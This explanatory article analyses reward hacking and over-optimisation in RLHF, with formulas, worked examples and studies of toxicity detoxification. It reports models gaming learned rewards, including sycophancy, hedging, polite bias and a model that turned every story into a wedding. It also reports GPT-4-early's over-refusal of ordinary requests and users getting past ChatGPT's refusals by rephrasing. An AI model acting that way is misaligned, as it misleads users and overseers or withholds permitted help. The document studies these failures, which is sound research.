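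The lack of improvement on bias is easier to explain by bias inherited from pretraining and a lack of relevant feedback than by reward hacking. Labellers recorded whether an output denigrated a protected group or contained violent or sexual content, but such outputs were so rare on customers' prompts that the team found no statistically significant differences between models. Comparisons drawn from similar prompts would have taught the reward model little about prejudice. The team had also tried asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text.

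Two of InstructGPT's harmless mistakes illustrate the difference between the explanations better than its toxic output does. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and listed theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few questions with false premises, which would be a coverage gap. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model said that the result could not be predicted accurately. They had told labellers to value humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that labellers therefore favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, the pumpkin answer is a small case of reward hacking.

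### ChatGPT's biased code

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and warned in its launch post that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions or show biased behaviour. OpenAI was using its moderation classifier to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, but expected the classifier to miss some cases and wrongly flag some safe content.

Within days, Steven Piantadosi, who heads a computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published examples of biased answers to coding requests. In one, ChatGPT wrote a program that classified only White or Asian men as good scientists, according to the Bloomberg article *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022). Piantadosi wrote that the filters had only "superficially masked" the bias and that simple tricks seemed to bypass them (@spiantado, 2022).

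Vock (2022) got a similar result for the New Statesman in *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem*, this time with a program that favoured only white men. When Vock asked outright for a racist story, ChatGPT refused.

Piantadosi's examples don't show how common biased answers were, because there is no count of all the attempts. He said he hadn't kept asking until he got a biased answer, but he did try again or adjust the request when ChatGPT refused. Other people got different, sometimes opposite, answers, although he maintained that the biased ones were typical.

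OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down" to help the company improve the system. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that OpenAI was leaving the problem to its users, and said it needed to look seriously at the model's architecture, training data and goals. (User ratings can also cause problems, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.) By the time Alba's article appeared, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to reply that race or gender is not an appropriate way to judge whether someone would be a good scientist.

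The experts journalists consulted blamed pretraining. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Alba that such systems rely on statistical associations among words, which can be biased. Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge told Vock that ChatGPT reproduces texts from the Internet, some of them explicitly or implicitly racist. Insider's *ChatGPT could be used for good* (2023) gives much the same account. Pretraining is probably where the association came from, but that doesn't explain why feedback training didn't remove it.

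The most likely reason is a gap in the examples used for training. OpenAI already had a relevant policy in its guidelines for the reviewers who assess ChatGPT's answers. It published the guidelines in February 2023, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the document dated from July 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. According to Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, the guidelines said that on a subject like racism, ChatGPT should describe people's viewpoints rather than "judge one group as good or bad". A program that ranks people by race plainly breaks that rule. But the rule affects training only if reviewers see examples to which they can apply it, and they may have seen many offensive questions and very few prejudiced programs. That would explain why ChatGPT refused an openly racist request but expressed a racist judgement in code.

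The variety of the answers is weak evidence for the same conclusion. If the reward had strongly favoured the prejudiced program, training should have made the answers more uniform. Instead, some were biased and some were the opposite, which suggests that training had not pushed the model firmly in either direction.

Reward hacking is still a possible explanation. Perhaps the reward model gave high scores to any complete, working program and low scores to refusals and objections. Training would then have made ChatGPT more likely to write the biased program, much as it made InstructGPT more likely to produce toxic text on request. To test this, someone would need to compare how often the model complied with the same requests before and after reward training, and how the reward model scored biased and unbiased programs. OpenAI's quick correction doesn't distinguish between the explanations,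 because a new filter or further training could have produced the new reply in either case.

In its launch post, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness and overuse of certain phrases to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and to the known problem of over-optimisation. It gave no such explanation for biased behaviour, and its later statements are general. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published in February 2023, the company accepted that many complaints about biased or offensive output had been valid and had revealed real limitations. It also promised research to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases" and acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes failed to refuse when it should, as quoted by Bass (2023) in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*.

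Some other failures from the same weeks came from users working around ChatGPT's refusals. Vock obtained openly racist articles by asking indirectly after ChatGPT refused his direct request. The biased program is harder to classify because Piantadosi also sometimes had to get past a refusal. But that explains only why ChatGPT answered, and the association between being a good scientist and being a white man had to come from the model.

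### GPT-4 before and after safety training

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 compares two versions of the model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with few safety measures. It trained GPT-4-launch further to be more helpful and less harmful, including with extra rewards from classifiers that applied written rules. More than 50 outside experts tested versions of the model for weaknesses. They found the base model hard to use, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. As a result, the system card can't show what the first round of feedback training changed.

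The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, to which the system card is attached, gives seven examples of requests that drew harmful answers from GPT-4-early, including requests for help with mass killing, money laundering and finding unlicensed guns. GPT-4-launch refused six of them. The exception was a request to restate an antisemitic sentiment in a form that a social media platform would leave up. GPT-4-early offered several ways to do so. GPT-4-launch didn't list any, but it partly met the request by writing a sentence expressing dislike of Jews.

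The user had asked for wording that would escape moderation, which explains why GPT-4-launch's answer was polite without assuming that the reward had selected for politeness. The answer still closely resembles cases in which training removes open abuse and leaves a politer version behind. OpenAI also says that it picked its examples by hand to illustrate particular risks, and one published answer from each version is too few to show whether GPT-4-launch gave such answers more or less often than GPT-4-early. The incomplete refusal best fits a coverage gap, in which training had taught the model to refuse many sorts of harmful request but generalized only partly to this one.

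OpenAI's own diagnosis partly supports that reading. OpenAI says that, after RLHF, GPT-4 could still behave badly on prompts for which the instructions to labellers had been "underspecified". But it also mentions undesired preferences of the reward model, which suggests that the ordinary score sometimes favoured the wrong answer. Training a policy to optimise that score could make it worse. OpenAI doesn't identify the preferences, so we can't trace any particular harmful answer to them.

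Feedback training may have caused too much caution. GPT-4-early sometimes refused innocent requests. In one example, it declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, saying it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. The launch version answered the question. If labellers punished harmful answers more than unnecessary refusals, refusing everything that sounded risky would be an easy way to earn a high score, but vague instructions to labellers could also have caused the refusals.

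The launch version did much better than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's overall measures. It responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The two models had different pretraining, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. For some of its other safety results, OpenAI counted how often its moderation classifier flagged the model's answers. OpenAI had also used this classifier to help sort the prompts for safety training, so both the training and the test could have left out kinds of harm that the classifier tended to miss.

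The system card is much less positive about bias. It says that both versions "continue to reinforce social biases and worldviews", and that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Training a model to refuse helps when a user openly invites it to demean a group, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does little when a harmless request gets a prejudiced answer, because the model has no reason to refuse the request.

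## How does a model come to exploit a learned reward?

InstructGPT probably gave its evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin because labellers liked caution and the reward model learned to score it highly. A reward model's training data records which of two responses a labeller chose, but not why. The model can therefore reduce its loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Correctness is one such feature, but it is much harder for a network to detect than bullet points are.

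### Features that go with approval

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four open reward models. People chose the response formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the response containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model could therefore beat chance on the pairs with one list just by preferring lists.

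To test how much the reward models relied on these features, the team made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of them: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so both responses in the pair were machine rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

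On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, but at −0.12 with people's.

A reward model's strong preference for a surface feature can match what people prefer. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. The 39.4% figure doesn't measure errors in everyday use, since the researchers designed the pairs to separate surface features from the differences in substance that normally come with them. But optimisation tends to separate them as well. If jargon raises the score, training produces more jargon, with or without expertise.

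None of the five features is prejudice, but a prejudiced answer can easily be long, vague and agreeable. (It can also have real merits that labellers reward, which is a harder problem.)

### From scores to probabilities

A reward model's mistakes do no harm until something optimises against them. How much harm they do then follows from the objective that PPO maximises. For a single prompt x, it is the sum, over all possible answers y, of

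π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ]

To find the policy that makes this as large as possible, define

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

If we substitute this for r(x, y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and the whole sum becomes

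β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives this standard result as "reference probability times exp(reward/β)", up to the constant Z.

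Dividing the formula for an answer a by the formula for an answer b removes Z:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = ρ(a|x) / ρ(b|x) · exp( ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) / β )

If two answers have the same score, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If one scores higher, training shifts the ratio in its favor by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in scores, whether or not the higher score is deserved.

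In an invented example, a reference model responds to some prompt with open hate 20% of the time, politely worded bias 20% of the time and a fair answer 60% of the time. The reward model gives open hate −4 but doesn't distinguish between the other two, giving both 0. With β at 1, the weights are 0.2 × e⁻⁴ = 0.0037 for open hate, 0.2 for polite bias and 0.6 for fair answers, for a total of 0.8037. Dividing each weight by that total lowers open hate to 0.5% and raises polite bias to 24.9%. Polite bias rises only because open hate nearly disappears, and the total share of harmful responses falls from 40% to about 25%.

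If polite bias now scores +1, perhaps because it sounds more confident, its weight becomes 0.2 × e = 0.544 and it makes up 47.4% of the answers. The total share of harmful answers rises from 40% to 47.7%, although open hate has almost vanished. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and polite bias then reaches 71.1%.

The table shows the same example for several values of β, with polite bias at +1 throughout.

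| β | Open hate | Polite bias | Total harm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 40% | −0.60 |
| 4 | 7.9% | 27.6% | 35.5% | −0.04 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 34.5% | 37.3% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 47.4% | 47.7% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0.71 |

Total harm falls at first and then climbs well above where it started, even though the average score improves at every step, as do the results of any safety check that counts only open hate. The early gains in score come mostly from removing open hate. Once that is nearly gone, the only way left to raise the score is to replace fair answers with polite bias.

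This arithmetic doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive anyone, or to have any representation of the reward model or of what a filter would catch.

Best-of-n sampling shows this even more clearly because it doesn't change the model. A developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, a politely biased answer is kept whenever at least one appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 59% for 4 draws and 97% for 16. The method uses only the ranking, so a lead of 0.01 points would have the same effect as a lead of 1 point.

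The formula describes a perfect optimiser, which real training only approximates. PPO adjusts parameters that all answers share, so if a network represents open hate and polite bias in similar ways, penalising open hate may also make polite bias less likely, even though the reward model never penalised polite bias. We can't work out from the formula how often this happens.

### The GPT model that always ended at a wedding

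In one extreme case, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally optimised a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story the prompt began, the model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, drawing on a 2022 blog post.

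Dharna and colleagues think labellers probably ranked wedding stories consistently as highly positive. Christiano puts more of the blame on the reward model. He suggests that it was weak at predicting sentiment and much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding got the highest score no matter how the story began.

Under the formula, even a small lead would be enough. Say that a wedding scores 0.2 points more than the next happiest event. With β at 0.1, training makes weddings about 7 times as likely relative to that event. With β at 0.02, it makes them about 22,000 times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer, even if the runner-up is almost as good. And because the score depended on the mood of the continuation rather than on how well it suited the story, the same ending came top for every prompt. (The blog post's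 authors tried only prompts from fiction, although fiction covers a lot.)

Each of these stories may have been acceptable by itself. The fault is visible only when someone reads several of them, but a reward model scores one text at a time. GPT-3's association of competence with men was also visible only across multiple texts, so a filter couldn't catch it. Suppose a reference model makes a competent banker a man twice as often as a woman, and the reward model scores the male version 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.1, the share of men rises from 67% to 84%.

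The wedding case is an anecdote without counts or training curves, so we can't tell from it when the model's writing began to worsen or how hard the team had optimised the model by then.

### Text that the reward model has never seen

The worked example had three kinds of answer with fixed scores. A real language model can write an almost unlimited variety of text, and its reward model was trained on only a tiny part of it. Rafailov and colleagues describe two common explanations for reward hacking under RLHF. One is that reward models learn misleading correlations, such as those with jargon and vagueness. The other is that the policy drifts into unfamiliar text, as Ziegler and colleagues had warned, where the reward model may give poor answers high scores.

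The two problems can make each other worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model trained on data in which the longer answer is always better. Its scores are right within the range of lengths in that data. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps but still raises the score. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, even when people would have preferred a short one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a model that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score. A reader would notice the repeated tokens immediately, but might mistake a long and confident answer for a good one.

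Ordinary noise in the scores would have a milder effect. Suppose that the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent random error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

points of true quality. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. That is disappointing, but the fraction is never negative, so this sort of noise can slow improvement without ever reversing it. If quality actually falls while the score rises, something else must be going on. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the relation between score and quality breaks down in unfamiliar text.

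### How quality rises and then falls

To see whether quality does fall, researchers need to measure it repeatedly during optimisation, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study. They defined its score as true quality and called it the "gold" reward. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, tracking both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

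They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold reward, R, followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for PPO:

best-of-n: R = d · ( a − b · d )

PPO: R = d · ( a − b · log d )

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Broadly, a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, after which the policy is worse than when it started. On the PPO curve, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Meanwhile, the proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to d.

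The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, before running the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many sets of data.

Larger reward models gave better gold scores and were harder to over-optimise. For both methods, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 of them reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty didn't help in the way one might hope. It stopped the policy sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy the gold reward was no better than without the penalty. In effect it was a way of stopping early. (The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.)

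The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold reward is itself a learned score. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, so it can't detect errors that both models share. Ziegler's labellers made this sort of error when they rewarded copied summaries. If InstructGPT's labellers overlooked politely worded prejudice, the gold reward probably doesn't penalise it either, and a policy could become more prejudiced without its gold score falling. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between labels and what people want is a further source of over-optimisation.

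They also couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

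√(log M) grows very slowly. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.53 to 3.55, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it only to 4.34. The exact form is uncertain because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model, in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

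gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the data term sets the limit. More optimisation can still help while K is smaller, but once the data term is smaller, moving further from the reference model gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Collecting more comparisons therefore lets a developer optimise harder, but only slightly.

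These results concern average quality over a mix of ordinary prompts. More comparisons of the same kind won't help with a prejudice that they never test.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, because it doesn't train a separate reward model at all. It starts from the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward in terms of the best policy's probabilities. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, the term β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

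loss = −log σ( β · log( π(a|x) / ρ(a|x) ) − β · log( π(b|x) / ρ(b|x) ) )

where a is the answer that the person chose, b is the one they rejected and σ is again the logistic function. The policy now doubles as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer depends on how much more likely it has made that answer than the reference model did.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, much as in the experiments with reward models. When β allowed a lot of movement, the best summaries often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.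 Gao's curve for PPO fitted these win rates too. The smallest models began to over-optimise almost at once, and the largest were more resistant, especially with IPO.

The cause must be somewhat different, since DPO in this form never generates new text for a reward model to score wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, which leaves the probabilities of all other answers poorly controlled. In their example, a prompt has three possible answers. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives them both 0% and the third 100%. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

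DPO has no evidence about whether an answer that nobody compared is good or bad. A gap in the data can therefore change the model's behaviour as well as leave old behaviour in place. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition, because DPO has no separate proxy reward for the policy to exploit.

This exploitation is also hard to spot from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit scores predicted people's choices had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. The win rates are also an imperfect measure because they use GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgement. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three newer models as judges, including GPT-4o, the models chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

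### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues try to bring these findings together in what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. True quality depends on many features of an answer, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator has to squeeze them all into one number, so very different answers can end up with the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally well, for example. They call this objective compression, and argue that two other forces act on it:

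- **Optimisation amplification.** Training pushes the policy towards the evaluator's blind spots, because high scores are cheaper to get there.
- **Co-adaptation.** When the policy and the evaluator change in response to each other, they may settle on shared blind spots instead of getting rid of them.

The hypothesis was proposed in a survey to organise other people's results, and it has not been tested directly. Its first two parts fit the evidence fairly well. Reward models do rely on a few conspicuous features, and optimisation does amplify them.

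Under the formula for the best policy, two answers with equal scores keep their original ratio, so compression alone doesn't favour the worse one. For example, a reference model might solve a hard problem correctly 1% of the time, produce a convincing but fabricated proof 10% of the time and fail obviously the other 89%. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of proof and training eliminates the obvious failures, about 91% of the answers will be fabrications and 9% will be valid. The ratio is still ten to one, but people who would have seen an obvious failure now see a convincing proof. The word "cheaper" matters in the hypothesis because bad answers can become common in this way without scoring higher than good ones, as long as convincing bad answers are easier to produce. The same could happen with prejudice on a subject where most of the reference model's polite answers are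 prejudiced.

The role of co-adaptation has less support, at least in ordinary over-optimisation. In Gao's experiments, quality still rose and then fell even though the reward models stayed fixed during training.

The hypothesis is also supposed to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, but the experiments did not show this pattern. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started from a better level and gained less from optimisation, but it over-optimised by about the same amount. In the DPO experiments, larger models over-optimised less, although under DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. None of these models was very capable by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves might not hold for a model that can actively manipulate its reward model.

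The curves don't show that reward hacking is "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", as Wang and colleagues claim, and the impossibility theorems sometimes cited for this rest on assumptions of their own. In most of these experiments the policy improved before it got worse, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have ended up with a better model than they started with. But finding that moment requires an independent measure of quality, and in the worked example a developer who could measure only open hate would never see a reason to stop.

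## What happens when a toxicity detector serves as the reward?

The rise in polite bias in that worked example was hypothetical. The most direct way to check whether it happens in practice is to train a model on a toxicity detector's score and have people read the model's output. Few studies have done both. In those that come close, open abuse fell sharply, and most of the damage people found was something other than hidden abuse.

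### Turning a toxicity score into a reward

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 this way. Their reward model was a classifier rather than a network trained on comparisons. They built it by training BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, on about 1.4 million online comments published by Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. They labelled a comment toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic, and non-toxic if none had.

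GPT-2 then sampled continuations of up to 20 tokens for sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The classifier gave a positive score to a continuation that looked harmless and a negative score to one that looked toxic. The reward was this score minus the usual KL penalty. Training compared it with the reward for the text GPT-2 produces when it always picks its most likely next token. PPO made the sampled continuation more likely if its reward was higher and less likely if its reward was lower.

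The table shows how often at least one of 20 continuations was toxic according to Perspective.

| Model | After a non-toxic prompt | After a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.4% | 70.0% |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 13.9% | 45.4% |
| Reward training | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The figures for plain GPT-2 are well below those Gehman and colleagues reported. Drawing 20 continuations instead of 25 explains little of the difference, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

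The published samples show some of what replaced the abuse. Given the opening "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being", the original GPT-2 produced a crude insult, while the reward-trained model wrote about an adviser responsible for a team's budget. Given other openings, the trained model wrote about a film studio's "key players" and somebody's role in growing a company. The grammar is shaky in places, but the text is readable.

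When the team removed the KL penalty, the model produced incoherent text, much as in the test by Ziegler and colleagues. One continuation repeated the fragment "cour" until it ran out of tokens. A toxicity classifier gives such text a good score because it isn't toxic.

Even with the penalty, the policy could move far from the original model. Faal and colleagues adjusted β during training to aim for a KL divergence of 18 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Removing toxic text takes far less. If half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, a policy that stopped writing them and kept the others in their original proportions would have moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Moving 18 nats by best-of-n sampling would take about 180 million continuations for each prompt. Most of the permitted divergence was therefore available for other changes, good or bad, that raised the score.

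Nobody can tell from this study whether those changes included more politely worded prejudice, because no people rated the output. Perspective is a poor substitute for human raters. It comes from the same company as the training comments and learned from similar text, so it probably misses some of the same toxicity as the reward model. The reward model found 90% of the toxic comments in a test. If it scored the kinds it missed the same as harmless text, the reward did not discourage the language model from producing them.

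Toxicity classifiers are known to mistake mentions of minorities for abuse, which was the paper's main concern. The team therefore also trained its classifier to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation as separate tasks. After the team trained GPT-2 against this classifier, the chance of at least one toxic continuation of Wikipedia openings about various groups fell from 37–52% to 2–3%. Openings about Asian Americans and European Americans both started at 37% but ended at 3.4% and 1.8% respectively. The extra tasks improved the classifier, but it is unclear how much they contributed to these results, because the team didn't train a second GPT-2 against a classifier without them.

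### When people check the output

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, trained their reward model on ChatGPT's preferences between pairs of answers and used a separate toxicity classifier only to measure the result. On 6,500 toxic prompts about minority groups, the classifier flagged 1.84% of the answers from their 13-billion-parameter model before reward training and 0.76% after 360 steps.

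The team also tried an improved version of the method in which, among other changes, they used GPT-4 to find about 1,000 prompts that drew harmful answers, had their own model rewrite each answer to be harmless, and added the pairs of answers to the reward model's training data. Toxicity fell as low as 0.31% during training, or about 20 answers in 6,500. Without these pairs, the lowest figure was 0.61%, the same as for the basic method.

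Human raters also judged answers to 240 prompts, 20 of which concerned safety. They were satisfied with 18 of the safety answers before reward training, 19 after the basic method and all 20 after the improved one. This agrees with the classifier, but 20 prompts are too few to reliably find a rare problem. If one answer in 20 contained subtle prejudice, a set of 20 would include no such answers about 36% of the time.

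As the model became less toxic, it also became less reliable, which the toxicity figures did not show. Under the basic method, the share of all answers that satisfied the raters fell from 63% before training to 58% in the middle and 55% near the end, even though the reward kept rising. Li and colleagues blame ChatGPT's labels. ChatGPT was good at recognising an attractive style, but on multiple-choice questions its preferences matched human ones only 48% of the time.

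OpenAI used a safety score as part of the reward for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models. One scores how well an answer complies with OpenAI's content policy, s, and the other how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h · s

A clear violation gets s = 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. An answer that withholds dangerous details but offers useful alternatives can still score well.

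When the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, harmful text that the safety model misses can score higher than harmless text. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a cautious one 0.6, and the full answer breaks the policy. If the safety model detects the violation, the full answer scores 0 and the cautious one 0.6. If it misses the violation, the full answer scores 0.9 and the cautious one still scores 0.6, because a user who wants something harmful finds the full answer more helpful. A reward that depends only on toxicity would score the missed harmful text no higher than harmless text.

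OpenAI's results suggest this was not a widespread problem. The team compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training rewarded correct refusals or used the new reward, and also compared GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3. Automatic graders and human reviewers both found that the new method made answers safer when a request had both legitimate and dangerous uses, and that the remaining violations were less severe. But more than half of the roughly 9,000 test prompts concerned illicit activities, and hate speech was just one of several topics covered by the rest. The comparison was also between two kinds of safety training, so it can't show whether subtle violations became more common as training went on.

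In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) report that using an ordinary toxicity classifier alone as the reward led mainly to harmless text. They also show that reward training can produce harmful text that classifiers miss when researchers deliberately aim for it, which ordinary RLHF does not do.

### Where automatic scores and human raters disagree

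The most careful comparison of automatic and human ratings comes from DeepMind. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three ways to make a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. None was reward training:

- **Data filtering.** They trained the model only on web documents with low Perspective scores. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents.
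- **Output filtering.** They drew up to four continuations and kept the first one to which a second classifier gave a very low toxicity score. If none qualified, they kept the lowest-scoring one.
- **Steering.** They adjusted the model's internal activations during writing, as Gehman and colleagues had done with GPT-2.

Output filtering is close to best-of-n sampling with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. With four draws, it moves the output by at most about 0.64 nats, far less than the 18 nats Faal's team allowed.

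The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, according to Perspective.

| Method | After a non-toxic prompt | After a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filtering | 17% | 41% |
| Output filtering | 5% | 31% |
| Steering | 25% | 76% |
| Data and output filtering | 1% | 8% |

For each method, the team then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations. The average human rating fell too, and the methods ranked in mostly the same order as they did under Perspective. About 70% of the rated samples came from the lower half of Perspective's scale, so the raters had a fair chance of noticing if the abuse had merely moved to text that Perspective scored as harmless. The fall in their average rating is evidence that the abuse had not merely moved.

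The ratings are weaker evidence about prejudice because the raters used Perspective's definition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues note that this definition typically leaves out subtle bias and bias that shows only across many samples. The instructions mentioned stereotypes but didn't make clear whether discriminatory political opinions counted as toxic.

The raters' judgments differed most from Perspective's scores on the texts it scored as most toxic. After the strongest detoxification, the raters judged most texts with scores above 0.75 to be harmless. One of these, an offer to teach the double bass and the bassoon in ten weeks, scored 0.95. Others were beer reviews or comparisons of truffle oils.

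This can happen even if the model learns nothing about the classifier. As with content filters, most alarms are false once toxic text is rare enough, and detoxification makes it rarer. If a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand, cutting toxic text from 2% to 0.02% lowers the share of alarms that are correct from about 94% to 14%.

These errors, in which a classifier flags harmless text, are the opposite of hidden harm, in which it passes text that people would object to. In both cases the score is no longer a good guide, but the two call for different responses. When the classifier is flagging harmless text, pushing the score down further would mostly remove more of that text, and Welbl and colleagues doubt that human raters would find the model any less toxic.

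Optimising against a classifier did not always make that classifier less accurate. For the original model, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49. It fell to 0.30 after the strictest data filtering, which used Perspective. Output filtering used the other classifier, whose correlation with the human ratings rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62, while Perspective's fell to 0.35. With all three methods together, Perspective's correlation was again 0.49. The samples were small, with only three texts in the highest band for the combined method, so each of these numbers is weak evidence on its own.

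### Losing text by and about minorities

Some kinds of text drew more false alarms than others. Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those by the original model and in 30.2% of those produced after the strictest data filtering. One of the flagged texts described a proud parent of a "beautiful gay son". A developer who kept trying to lower the score would soon be removing text of this kind.

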